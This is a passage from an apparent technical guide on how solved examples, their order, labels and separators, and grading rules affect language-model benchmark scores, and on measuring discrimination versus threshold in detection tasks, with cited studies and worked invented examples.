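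Some benchmark designers use solved examples anyway, so that scores depend less on how well the evaluator words the instructions. *CME-SpectrumBench* (Wong, Tennyson and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models can analyse measurements from physics experiments. Almost every question includes three solved spectra, from which the model has to work out a method for the fourth. The evaluator still influences the score, because someone has to choose the examples and their order.

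In early tests, the models sometimes repeated an answer from the examples instead of analysing the new spectrum. Wong and colleagues then made sure that the answers to the examples and the test question never overlapped, so that copying couldn't earn marks by luck. This is a sensible precaution, since in a four-option multiple-choice test a copied letter would be right about a quarter of the time. However, a model that copies now loses marks on spectra that it might have read correctly with no example to copy. The evaluator can measure this by counting how many wrong answers match an answer in the prompt.

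### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Models may be more consistent than their scores suggest, with most of the variation coming from graders that reject correct answers in an unexpected form. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues this after testing seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 wordings of each prompt. The study compared conventional scoring rules with a language model that judged whether each response meant the same as the correct answer.

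On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 wordings under conventional scoring. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with half a point when the judge scored the answers. With the judge, the average correlation between the four open models' rankings under two different wordings also rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order every time. A better scoring rule could work as well as the judge. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the conventional grader already recognised equivalent expressions, and its rankings were about as stable as the judge's.

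This is strong evidence that a bad grader can create most of the apparent sensitivity, but it has two limits. The conventional method for the multiple-choice tests compared the probabilities the model gave to the answer options, without letting it write anything, so switching to the judge changed how the model answered as well as how the answer was marked. Even with the judge, the correlation for the same four models on GPQA reached only 0.50.

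Average scores can again stay steady while the answers to individual questions change. Human annotators marked one model's responses to 50 questions from each benchmark, under all 12 wordings. The model was consistently right or consistently wrong on only 52% of the GPQA questions and 68% of the MATH questions. Hua and colleagues treat these figures as high agreement. They may be good enough for someone who wants an average score, but rewording the prompt still changed whether the model was right on nearly half of the GPQA questions, and a better answer extractor would not fix that.

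Hua and colleagues varied the wording and not the solved examples, so the GSM8K experiment is a more direct test of the objection for examples. There, the prompted extractor plays the part of the better grader:

| Model and prompt | Fixed pattern | Prompted extractor | No examples | Gap due to reading | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, one example | 3.0% | 86.9% | 88.6% | 83.9 | 1.7 |
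| Mathstral, one example | 60.8% | 72.2% | 83.8% | 11.4 | 11.6 |
| Mathstral, eight examples | 73.0% | 73.0% | 83.8% | 0.0 | 10.8 |

The objection is almost entirely right for Qwen, half right for Mathstral with one example, and wrong for Mathstral with eight. An evaluator can't know in advance which case applies, but can find out with little effort.

### A procedure for deciding

1. Run the same questions with no examples and with a few. Give both versions the same instructions, including the answer format and, if the model doesn't reason by default, a request to reason. Otherwise the examples may get credit for what the instructions could have done.
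2. Save the full outputs and count the invalid answers in each version. Read a few dozen of them, along with some that the grader marked wrong. An extractor that takes the last number will almost always find one, so a low count of invalid answers doesn't show that it found the right number.
3. Grade the saved outputs again with a second extractor that works differently, and check a sample of its decisions by hand. This doesn't require running the tested model on the questions again.
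4. Count the wrong answers that match an answer from the examples.

Suppose the tutoring company from the previous section does this with its 500 word problems and gets these invented results:

| | No examples | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, first extractor | 380 (76.0%) | 425 (85.0%) |
| Invalid answers | 70 | 5 |
| Correct, second extractor | 438 (87.6%) | 429 (85.8%) |

The examples add nine points when the first extractor reads the answers. The second extractor finds 58 correct answers among the 70 that the first couldn't read, which puts the version without examples 1.8 points ahead. To measure mathematical ability, the company should use the second extractor and can leave the examples out. If its software reads only the first format, it should try a clearer format instruction, which may work as well as the examples and needs a shorter prompt.

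If the prompt with examples had still scored much higher after regrading, the company should have tried stating in the instructions what the examples conveyed, such as what counts as a correct answer. If a better instruction closes the gap, the original zero-shot prompt was unclear and its score was too low. If it doesn't, the examples are giving the model knowledge or a method that it lacks without them.

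## Choosing the examples, their order and their format

An evaluator who puts solved examples in a prompt must also choose which examples to use, their order and the text that separates them. Evaluation harnesses often have defaults for these choices. Each choice can change a score by several points, and in some experiments a single choice changed it by tens of points.

### Biases towards particular labels

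Much of the early evidence comes from GPT-3 and SST-2, a set of film-review sentences that a model must label positive or negative. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) gave a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 four solved examples in every possible order. Changing the order could raise accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. With two examples, swapping them lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%.

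They traced these swings to biases towards certain answers. GPT-3 tended to predict labels that appeared often in the examples or near the end of them. When three positive examples came before one negative example, it answered "negative" nearly 90% of the time, although the test had equal numbers of both.

The same thing happened when the answers were facts instead of labels. With four examples in the prompt, 50.2% of GPT-3's answers repeated an answer from the examples, when only 24.7% should have. GPT-3 also preferred words that were common in its training text. In a test with 14 equally frequent topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Accuracy on that test fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one, because the model often repeated the example's label.

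In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2021), Lu, Bartolo and colleagues tried all 24 orders of four examples on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of different sizes. On the SST-2 sentiment test, some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%. When accuracy was low, the model usually gave one label far too often. Accuracy varied less for larger models on some tasks. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, the standard deviation was 0.6 points on SST-2 but 7.3 points on classifying sentences as subjective or objective.

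How well an order worked with one model barely predicted how well it worked with another. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% with the next size down. The accuracy rankings of the 24 orders for two sizes of GPT-3 had a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship. So if an evaluator tunes the order on one model and uses it for every model, the comparison will probably favour that model.

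### Contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction called *contextual calibration*. The evaluator keeps the instructions and examples but replaces the test question with an input with no content, such as "N/A". An unbiased model should then give every label the same probability, so any difference is an estimate of the bias that the prompt creates.

Let b(y) be the probability of label y for the empty input, and p(y) its probability for a real question. The corrected probability is

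q(y) = [p(y) / b(y)] / Σ [p(y′) / b(y′)], summed over all labels y′

Suppose the empty input gives 0.7 for positive and 0.3 for negative, and a real review gives 0.6 and 0.4.

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Empty input, b | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Review, p | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| p / b | 0.857 | 1.333 |
| Divided by their total, 2.190 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The correction changes the answer from positive to negative because the model rated the review as mildly positive, but less positive than an empty input. With two labels, the correction is the same as moving the cut-off, so here the harness accepts "positive" only if the model gives it a probability above 0.7. For one SST-2 prompt, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3's accuracy would reach 94% with a cut-off of 0.68 instead of the usual 0.5.

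The correction often raised accuracy a great deal. On a test of sorting news articles by topic, with four examples, it raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy from 61.0% to 85.9% and cut the standard deviation between example sets from 10.9 points to 1.3. Sometimes it lowered accuracy slightly, as when a model's score at picking out flight dates fell from 97.9% to 95.5%. The size of the gain also depends on the empty input. On SST-2 with one example, accuracy rose from 66.5% to 69.1% when the empty input was "the", and to 79.4% when it was "the man". Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities from three different empty inputs.

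*Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models* (2022) also reported mixed results on BLOOM, an open model. With eight examples, contextual calibration raised the average over several tasks from 75.8% to 78.4% but lowered one task from 78.6% to 75.8%. Lu and colleagues found that calibration made GPT-2 much more accurate but left large differences between example orders. This makes sense if a bad order does more than bias every answer equally towards one label, since adjusting a single cut-off can only correct a constant bias.

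Contextual calibration suits fewer tests now than it did in 2021. It needs the probability of each label, which is easy to get when the model answers in one word but not when it reasons at length first. It also assumes that the model should give every label the same probability when the input is empty, which is doubtful if one label is much more common in the test. Evaluators who use it should also report the raw score, because people normally use the model without the correction.

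### Whether the labels need to be right

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested 12 early models, including GPT-3, on classification and multiple-choice tasks, and found that accuracy barely fell when the labels in the examples were replaced with random ones. It mattered more that the examples showed which labels were available, what kind of text to expect and how to lay out the answer.

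In a later study, Wei and colleagues (2023) found that larger models do follow changed labels, learning new label rules from the examples (cited in Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2026, *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*).

The two findings are compatible. Random labels contain no rule to learn, so a model may do best by relying on what it learned about reviews in training. But if every favourable review in the prompt is labelled "negative", the labels follow a consistent rule, and a model that applies it will get almost every test question wrong. An evaluator should therefore worry most about systematic labelling mistakes, such as two label names swapped in a data file. These mistakes could lower a capable model's score more than a weak one's.

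### Correct examples that lower the score

Qiu and colleagues asked whether an example can do harm when its label is right. They separate an example's correctness from its usefulness. An example is correct if its answer is the one that the task's rules require. Its usefulness is the amount by which it reduces the error rate:

usefulness of example i = (error rate without i) − (error rate with i)

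An example's usefulness is the change in accuracy when an evaluator adds it to a prompt and keeps everything else the same. Suppose a model gets 6% of questions wrong with 31 examples and 9% wrong with one more. The added example has a usefulness of −3 percentage points, even if its label is correct. Unlike the correctness of the label, usefulness also depends on the other examples, the model and the test questions.

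To test this, Qiu and colleagues gave models 32 examples from a version of SST-2 and edited some of them to reverse their meaning. For instance, they changed "I can say" to "I can't say" in "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful". They changed the labels to match, so every example remained correct. They left the test sentences unchanged, and each prompt told the model that the task was sentiment analysis. They averaged results over 100 random draws for each share of edited examples.

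A fall in accuracy could simply mean that the edits had removed helpful examples or confused the model about the task. As a control, they replaced the example sentences with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east." These are some of the accuracies from their appendix:

| Model | No examples | 32 original | 16 of 32 edited | All 32 edited | All 32 neutral facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
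| Llama-2-7B | 96.4% | 100.0% | 95.0% | 56.9% | 85.6% |
| Llama-2-70B | 97.3% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 87.6% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 98.9% | 96.6% | 66.0% | 95.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Gemma-4-2B | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.1% | 83.2% | 100.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 99.1% | 100.0% | 99.3% | 92.1% | 99.5% |
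| Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 92.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 100.0% |

Llama-3.1-8B scored 32 points lower with 32 correct but edited examples than with none. Neutral facts lowered its score by only 3 points, so most of the drop came from the content of the edited examples. The effect persists in small models from 2026 but has nearly disappeared in the largest ones tested.

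The right-hand columns are an extreme case, since few evaluators would choose 32 examples that all contain a reversal. When half the examples were edited, none of the 15 models lost more than 5 points. The test was also small, probably 110 sentences worth 0.9 points each, since every zero-shot score is a multiple of 1/110. Averaging over 100 draws evens out chance differences in the prompt examples, but not in the choice of test sentences.

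### Why a correct example can mislead

Qiu and colleagues think that the model uses the examples to infer what kind of input to expect as well as what the labels mean. If most examples contain a reversal, the model may treat reversal as part of the rule and apply it to ordinary sentences. They describe the prompt as a mixture of original and edited examples that don't all carry equal weight. If 8 of 32 examples are edited, they make up 25% of the examples. But if each has twice the influence of an original, they make up 16/(16 + 24) = 40% of the evidence the model uses. Nobody can observe these weights directly, and Qiu and colleagues present the account as an abstraction, not a full description of the mechanism.

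A simpler possibility is that the models copied the label of whichever example looked most like the test sentence. An original sentence and its edited version share nearly all their words but have opposite labels. On edited test sentences, Llama-2-7B scored 93.6% with no examples, 48.0% with original examples and 88.7% with edited ones, which is the pattern such copying would produce. When the researchers made the edited examples look less like the originals, scores fell less, as long as only a small share of the examples were edited.

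Neither explanation covers every model. Qwen3.5-2B scored 58.2% on the edited test sentences without examples, but 15.8% with edited examples that matched them. The second score is far below chance, so the model must have been reversing labels fairly consistently.

The position of the edited examples also mattered, but not always as the GPT-3 results would suggest. With 28 of the 32 examples edited, Llama-2-7B did worse when the edited ones were at the end of the list, next to the question, than when they were at the start (58.1% against 70.1%). Llama-3.1-8B did worse when they were at the start (85.2% against 92.8%). An evaluator therefore can't make an unhelpful example safe by moving it to the start of the list.

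Two further tests edited the examples without changing their answers. In a set of hard logic problems, Qiu and colleagues added distracting facts to eight examples and shuffled their premises. Qwen2.5-14B's score fell from 74.5% to 67.6%, but Qwen3.5-27B's fell only from 87.1% to 86.6%. Gemma-4-31B scored 87.3% with no examples and 85.9% with the unedited ones, so even unedited examples can lower a score by a point or so. In a set of complex maths word problems, adding irrelevant numbers to the examples lowered Llama-2-7B's score from 50.5% to 28.2% but did not lower the scores of the two larger Llama-2 models.

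The experiments used Qwen3.5 with its reasoning mode off. A model that writes out its reasoning may well recover from a misleading example, but the experiments didn't test this.

### Order and selection in newer models

The order of examples still affects scores in newer models, though much less than it did in GPT-3. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the effect of changing the order with the effect of changing the examples. They drew ten sets of examples, put each set in ten orders and tested every combination on 500 questions. They tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters and GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5 model.

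The average standard deviation was 1.97 points when only the order changed and 2.25 points when only the examples changed. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of ten orders would be about 6 points apart. That is much smaller than the 39 points Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3, but still enough to reverse many comparisons between models.

On GSM8K, the figures were 1.39 points for order and 2.20 for selection. GPT-5 nano was more sensitive to order (2.34 points) than to selection (1.98). Some of that 2.34 may be ordinary variation between runs, which the design does not separate from the effect of order.

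Li and colleagues also searched for good orders by scoring up to 128 of them on a set of development questions, then using the best one on the test. In classification tasks, the chosen order reached about 99% of the accuracy of the best order on the test itself, and about 250 development questions were enough. But the best order for GSM8K did no better than an average order on MATH, and vice versa. A search like this is reasonable for an elicited score, but it would be a mistake to reuse an order because it worked well on another benchmark.

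The right number of examples is hard to determine from a few runs. In *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, Schoch and Ji (2025) drew five sets of 20 examples and put each set in 20 random orders. They then added the examples to the prompt one at a time and measured accuracy at each step, using eight older models and eight language tasks. On average, most of the improvement came from the first eight examples, which agrees with earlier advice. In individual runs, however, accuracy kept rising and falling up to the 20th example. Whether one example gave better accuracy than none depended on which example was used.

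They then tried keeping the examples that had done best on average. With Llama-2-13B on one task, these gave steadier but less accurate results than random examples. This was a single test, but it suggests that an example's average performance is a poor predictor of how well it will work in a new combination.

### One example's label, five years later

The label of a single example still matters in small models. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) tested five models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on three datasets for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Only one dataset, MNLI, has three labels, which mark whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral).

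When the prompt contained one example, an entailment example gave the best result in 11 of the 15 model-dataset combinations. For Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 on MNLI, the differences between entailment and neutral examples were statistically significant (p = 0.015). Mistral 7B showed no significant effect on any dataset. Dikaios and colleagues don't know why entailment examples work better.

They also measured how far each model's mix of answers was from the true mix, using the *total variation distance*, which is the share of answers that would have to change label for the two mixes to match. Llama 3.2's distance on MNLI was 0.260 with no examples, 0.278 with an entailment example and 0.607 with a neutral one. MNLI has three labels in equal numbers, so a distance of 0.607 means the model gave one label about 94% of the time (0.333 + 0.607).

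The distance also limits accuracy. If a share d of the answers must change for the mix to be right, at least that share is wrong, so accuracy can't exceed 1 − d. With the neutral example, Llama 3.2 could not have scored above 39.3%, however well it matched that mix of answers to the sentences.

More examples fixed this problem for one model. With one example, Phi-4 Mini's answers on MNLI collapsed to a single label, and it still did badly with up to five. With 15, it almost matched Gemma 2, the best model in the study, at about 81% accuracy. An evaluator who stopped at five would have badly underestimated it. Llama 3.1, however, got its best results on all three datasets with just one example.

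Dikaios and colleagues did not vary the order of the examples. They also chose each model's best prompt using the same questions they report scores on, so those best scores are probably a little high.

Solved examples don't remove order effects within the test question. In *The Order Effect*, Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini which of two answers a person would prefer. Even with solved examples in the prompt, shuffling the two answers lowered its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, from 0.55 to 0.48.

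### The character between examples

Formatting can matter as much as content. Sclar and colleagues (2023) found that changes such as different spacing or capitals could move a model's score by up to 76 points on some language tasks. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character that separates one example from the next. They tried 30 separators, including a new line and common punctuation marks. The MMLU results from their appendix include:

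| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Difference | Score with a new line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7% (ampersand) | 52.0% (new line) | 18.3 | 52.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.1% (dollar sign) | 65.0% (exclamation mark) | 25.0 | 52.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.8% (question mark) | 60.2% (exclamation mark) | 29.4 | 54.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.2% (closing bracket) | 80.2% (exclamation mark) | 16.1 | 80.1% |
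| GPT-4o | 33.0% (question mark) | 78.6% (at sign) | 45.6 | 67.1% |

The "±23%" variation given in the abstract is the difference between the lowest and highest scores, not 23 points in either direction.

Su and colleagues also write that changing the separator can put any model in the lead, but their tables don't support this if every model gets the same separator. Among the three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Qwen led with 25 of the 30 separators, Gemma with 5 and Llama with none. Llama could lead only if the other two were tested with a different separator from Llama's. Still, using the same separator for every model doesn't remove the problem, because the choice of separator can change which model leads. Gemma beat Qwen by 1.6 points with a new line and lost by 4.9 with an exclamation mark.

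Separators may matter less than this in a careful evaluation. Su and colleagues used a deliberately simple setup and weren't trying to get the best score from each model. The harness scored the open models by comparing the probabilities of the answer letters, a kind of scoring that Hua and colleagues found to exaggerate sensitivity to wording. GPT-4o wrote out its answers, and the first rule for extracting them didn't work properly. With the replacement rule, 28 of its 30 scores fell between 61.0% and 78.6%. The other two, for the question mark and the colon, may partly reflect answers that the new rule couldn't extract.

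The effect also varies with the benchmark and the model's training. On ARC-Challenge, Qwen's scores stayed within 1.8 points. After Su and colleagues gave a small Llama model some further ordinary instruction training, its MMLU scores ranged only from 57.0% to 58.1% across all 30 separators. This left almost no room for training with varied separators to reduce the variation further, as they had hoped it would.

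Part of the effect may arise because separators that clearly mark where an example ends make the prompt easier to read. When Llama-3.1-8B had to look up an entry in a list, its attention to the right entry, a measure of how strongly it draws on that part of the text, was 25% higher with a new line between entries than with a space.

That would also explain why naming the separator in the instructions helped. Adding that one sentence raised Qwen's average MMLU score from 49.7% to 63.9%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 39.8% to 42.7%. The models in the study all date from 2024, so we can't infer from these results how sensitive this year's frontier models are to the separator.

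### Building the example set

These steps cover the problems above for a typical benchmark.

1. **Draw the examples from a separate split.** Most datasets have training questions for this purpose. If there are none, take the examples out of the test set and leave them out of every run, including the zero-shot one, so that all runs use the same questions. Dikaios and colleagues removed 150 questions in this way.
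2. **Remove near-duplicates of test questions.** A simple check is to divide the number of different words that two texts share by the number of different words in both together. "I can say this film is wonderful" and "I can't say this film is wonderful" share six words out of eight, which gives 0.75. Read the closest pairs by hand, because a near-duplicate can give away the answer or, as here, suggest the opposite one.
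3. **Balance the labels.** With three labels, use three, six or nine examples. In a multiple-choice test, balance the letters of the correct answers too. Detection tasks, where one label may be rare, need more thought.
4. **Compare the examples with the test questions.** Check that the labels are right, then check that length, style and difficulty are similar. If half the examples contain a negation and hardly any test questions do, draw again.
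5. **Shuffle the order at random, and use the same orders for every model.** One fixed order suits a product that will always use that prompt. A new order for each question averages out much of the order effect, but it also hides how large the effect is. Either way, a single draw of examples is not enough to show how much the score depends on them.
6. **Choose a plain separator and keep it.** A new line or a blank line is a sensible default. Name it in the instructions if the examples run over several lines, and try one alternative on practice questions.
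7. **Make any choice that depends on scores using practice questions.** This includes the number of examples, the order and the separator.
8. **Save the finished prompts.** Record the random seed, the separator and the identity of each example in order. A seed alone may not be enough, since an updated dataset or a new version of the harness can produce different examples from the same seed.

Evaluators can also count how often the model gives each label. Suppose the tutoring company wants a model to sort 300 word problems by topic, with 100 on each of three topics. Its prompt has six examples, two per topic, and the last two are about fractions.

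| | Fractions | Percentages | Geometry | Distance from the true mix | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 100 | 100 | 100 | | |
| Answers, fractions examples last | 180 | 70 | 50 | 80/300 = 0.27 | 73.3% |
| Answers, examples shuffled | 110 | 98 | 92 | 10/300 = 0.03 | 96.7% |

If the first prompt scores 70%, the model is within 3.3 points of the highest score possible with that mix of answers, so the company should suspect the prompt before concluding that the model can't tell fractions from geometry. The second prompt removes most of the imbalance, but the model could still be putting many problems under the wrong topic, which only the accuracy score would show.

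## Positive and negative cases in detection tasks

In a detection task, the model decides whether an item belongs to a category, such as functions with a security flaw or posts that break the law. Positive cases are solved examples that belong to the category, and negative cases are solved examples that don't. Adding them to the prompt may help the model distinguish the two, or it may only make the model more likely to answer yes. Both effects can raise a benchmark score, even though answering yes more often doesn't make the model better at detection.

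### Discrimination and threshold

Suppose the tutoring company wants a model to flag pupils' solutions that contain a mistake. One pupil forgets the eggs that Janet bakes with and works out her takings as (16 − 3) × 2 = $26. The model should flag this solution and pass one that correctly reaches $18. Two rates describe how well it does:

true-positive rate (TPR, or recall) = flagged solutions with a mistake / all solutions with a mistake

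false-positive rate (FPR) = flagged correct solutions / all correct solutions

We can think of the model as giving each solution a suspicion score and flagging those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both the share of wrong solutions it flags and the share of correct solutions it flags. Better discrimination widens the gap between the scores of wrong and correct solutions, so the model can catch more mistakes without raising more false alarms.

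Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human judgement, measures the two separately. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

d′ = z(TPR) − z(FPR)

c = −½ × [z(TPR) + z(FPR)]

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Discrimination, d′, is 0 when the model flags both kinds of item equally often. The threshold, c, is positive when the model leans toward answering no. The formulas are approximate because they assume that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of item.

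Dong and colleagues found two small models with nearly the same balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on items that need a tool call and the accuracy on items that don't) on a test of when to call a software tool. Gemma-2-9B scored 0.65 and rarely called the tool, even when it should have. Phi-3.5-mini scored 0.64 and called it most of the time, often when it shouldn't have. The two models need opposite corrections, which can't be seen from balanced accuracy alone.

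### How prevalence changes the verdict

*Precision* is the share of flagged items that really belong to the category. F1 combines it with the true-positive rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × TPR / (precision + TPR)

Precision also depends on *prevalence*, the share π of all items that belong to the category:

precision = π × TPR / [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR]

Suppose the company tries two sets of examples. Context A gives a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.30, and context B gives 0.80 and 0.10. These are the invented results for 1,000 solutions:

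| Solutions with a mistake | Context | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | A | 475 | 150 | 25 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 500 | B | 400 | 50 | 100 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| 100 | A | 95 | 270 | 5 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| 100 | B | 80 | 90 | 20 | 0.47 | 0.59 |

Contexts A and B tie on a benchmark in which half the solutions are wrong. When only a tenth are wrong, B leads by 18 points, although the model flags correct and wrong solutions at the same rates as before. The model tells correct from wrong solutions about equally well in both contexts, with a d′ of 2.17 for A and 2.12 for B. The contexts differ almost entirely in how readily the model flags a solution, with c at −0.56 for A and 0.22 for B.

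When a tenth of the solutions are wrong, A catches 15 more mistakes than B but raises 180 more false alarms, or 12 for each extra mistake caught. The company might still prefer A if a teacher can dismiss a false alarm in seconds.

A detector that answers yes to every item can also get a misleadingly high F1. If half the items are positive, it has a TPR of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. If only a tenth are positive, its F1 falls to 0.18.

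### How the mix of examples moves the threshold

Balanced examples can make a model flag a rare category too often, though they are a natural choice when the labels are equally common. Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher (2026), in *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*, tested this on German posts, about 13% of which met the legal definition of a defamatory offence. Each prompt had eight examples, of which either four were positive or about one was, in proportion to the data. The last two columns below are approximate because they are calculated from the published averages and the 13% prevalence.

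| Model | Examples | TPR | Precision | FPR | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 26B | Balanced | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 1.7 |
| | Proportional | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 1.6 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | Balanced | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.2 |
| | Proportional | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Balanced | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 1.3 |
| | Proportional | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.04 | 1.2 |
| EuroLLM 22B | Balanced | 0.85 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.9 |
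| | Proportional | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 1.2 |

When given proportional examples, all four models flagged fewer posts, but three of them hardly changed in how well they told defamatory posts from others. Yet the main score, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, rose from 0.571 to 0.677 for Gemma-4 E4B. Someone who saw only that score would probably conclude that the proportional examples had taught the model something about defamation.

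Large models can also have badly placed thresholds. When the prompt gave only the titles of the relevant laws and no examples, GPT-5.5 flagged every criminal post and about six in ten of the non-criminal ones.

An example set with only one label can have a much stronger effect. In *In-Context Fixation* (2026), such sets reduced the accuracy of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to 0%. Replacing the last of eight examples with one that had the opposite label restored accuracy to 100%, but replacing the first had no effect.

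Telling a model how common positive cases are can also move its threshold. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, and told them that either 20% or 80% were AI-written. The higher figure made the models more likely to answer "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, they gave nearly every text the same answer whatever the prompt said. Their ability to tell the two kinds of text apart changed much less, and in no consistent direction. Stating the true prevalence isn't a dependable correction, because five of the six fully trained models overreacted, shifting their log odds 1.3 to 3.9 times as much as the stated figures justified.

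Labelled examples did improve discrimination in the same study. Laubrock calculated discrimination (d′) from the probabilities of the two answers, so a change in threshold couldn't produce the gain. With 16 balanced examples, d′ rose reliably in 8 of 11 tests on short chat messages and 4 of 6 on textbook summaries, whereas two examples hardly helped. Some models still discriminated poorly. The fully trained Gemma 3 4B went from −0.72 to −0.27 on the chats, so it still tended to rate the human messages as more AI-like than the AI ones.

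### Look-alike negatives

The choice of negative cases matters because they show the model where the category ends. A correct solution that closely resembles the pupil's wrong one shows which difference makes the pupil's wrong, whereas a correct answer to an unrelated problem gives the model little information about which mistakes to look for in Janet's problem.

*Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (Neumüller, Boll and colleagues, April 2026) tested this on algorithm recognition. The models had to determine whether Java code from a real project implemented a given algorithm, such as bubble sort or binary search. A preliminary test compared two kinds of negative cases, unrelated code and look-alikes, such as another sorting method when the target was bubble sort. The look-alikes generally worked better, so the main experiment used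 only those.

The models rated each piece of code from 0 to 4, and the researchers counted ratings at or above a threshold as a yes. The table gives F1, with precision and recall in brackets:

| Examples | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 70B | Mixtral 8x22B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 (0.64, 0.91) | 0.70 (0.67, 0.80) | 0.67 (0.59, 0.90) |
| Two negative | 0.73 (0.71, 0.84) | 0.76 (0.75, 0.83) | 0.71 (0.66, 0.86) |
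| Two positive | 0.76 (0.73, 0.91) | 0.77 (0.72, 0.92) | 0.75 (0.82, 0.73) |
| Two of each | 0.77 (0.77, 0.86) | 0.77 (0.73, 0.91) | 0.74 (0.75, 0.81) |
| Four of each | 0.77 (0.78, 0.86) | 0.78 (0.73, 0.91) | 0.75 (0.81, 0.77) |

Two positive examples gave most of the benefit. They raised GPT-4o mini's precision without lowering its recall, and raised both for Llama. Moving a threshold normally raises one and lowers the other, so these models probably became better at recognising the algorithms. Mixtral's result is less convincing because its precision rose while its recall fell. On a separate part of the data, the prompt without examples achieved a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.69 with a threshold of 4, so a stricter threshold probably explains much of Mixtral's change.

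Neumüller and colleagues chose the threshold with the best F1 for each model and prompt, based on the same code they report scores for. This removes much of the threshold effect from the comparison, but someone using the detector has to choose a threshold in advance. For GPT-4o mini, the best threshold was 3 without examples, 2 with two positive examples and 4 with two negative ones. Keeping it at 3 would have added score differences between the prompts that were unrelated to how well the model tells positive cases from negative ones.

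The experiment doesn't show how to divide a fixed number of examples between the two classes. Going from two positive examples to two positive and two negative ones also doubled the total, and there was no test with four positives alone. Using eight examples also tripled Llama's time per piece of code.

The results also include a small, incidental demonstration of the prevalence effect. To save money, the researchers ran GPT-4o mini's example tests on a reduced dataset with only a tenth of the negatives for two of the algorithms. Without examples, the model's precision was 0.64 on the reduced dataset and 0.60 on the full one, while its recall was almost the same on both.

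### Choosing examples by mistakes or by similarity

Vulnerability detection is a harder test because a security flaw may be a single missing check, and whether a function is safe can depend on code outside it. *On the Difficulty of Selecting Few-Shot Examples for Effective LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Hannan, Jia and colleagues, October 2025) compares two ways of choosing 20 examples for this task. One picks functions the model has misjudged, in the hope of correcting its weaknesses. The other picks the functions most similar to the one being tested. The researchers conclude that careful selection helps in Python and JavaScript but has little effect in C and C++.

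In Python, adding similar examples raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 76.3% to 89.5%. It caught 32 of the 38 flawed functions both with and without examples, but its false alarms on the 38 functions without flaws fell from 12 to 2. The model was clearly better at telling the two groups apart, though this result comes from one run on a small test. The Python data also covers only four types of flaw, so a similar example may often show nearly the same bug.

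The JavaScript gains are less impressive than they look. Gemma-3-4B's F1 rose from 0.574 to 0.840 with examples chosen from its mistakes, but the model was labelling every package as flawed. Its recall was therefore 100%, and its accuracy was 72.5%, the share of flawed packages in the test. Examples chosen by similarity did slightly better, with an accuracy of 75.8%. For GPT-5-mini, no selection method beat random examples, which gave 79.4% accuracy.

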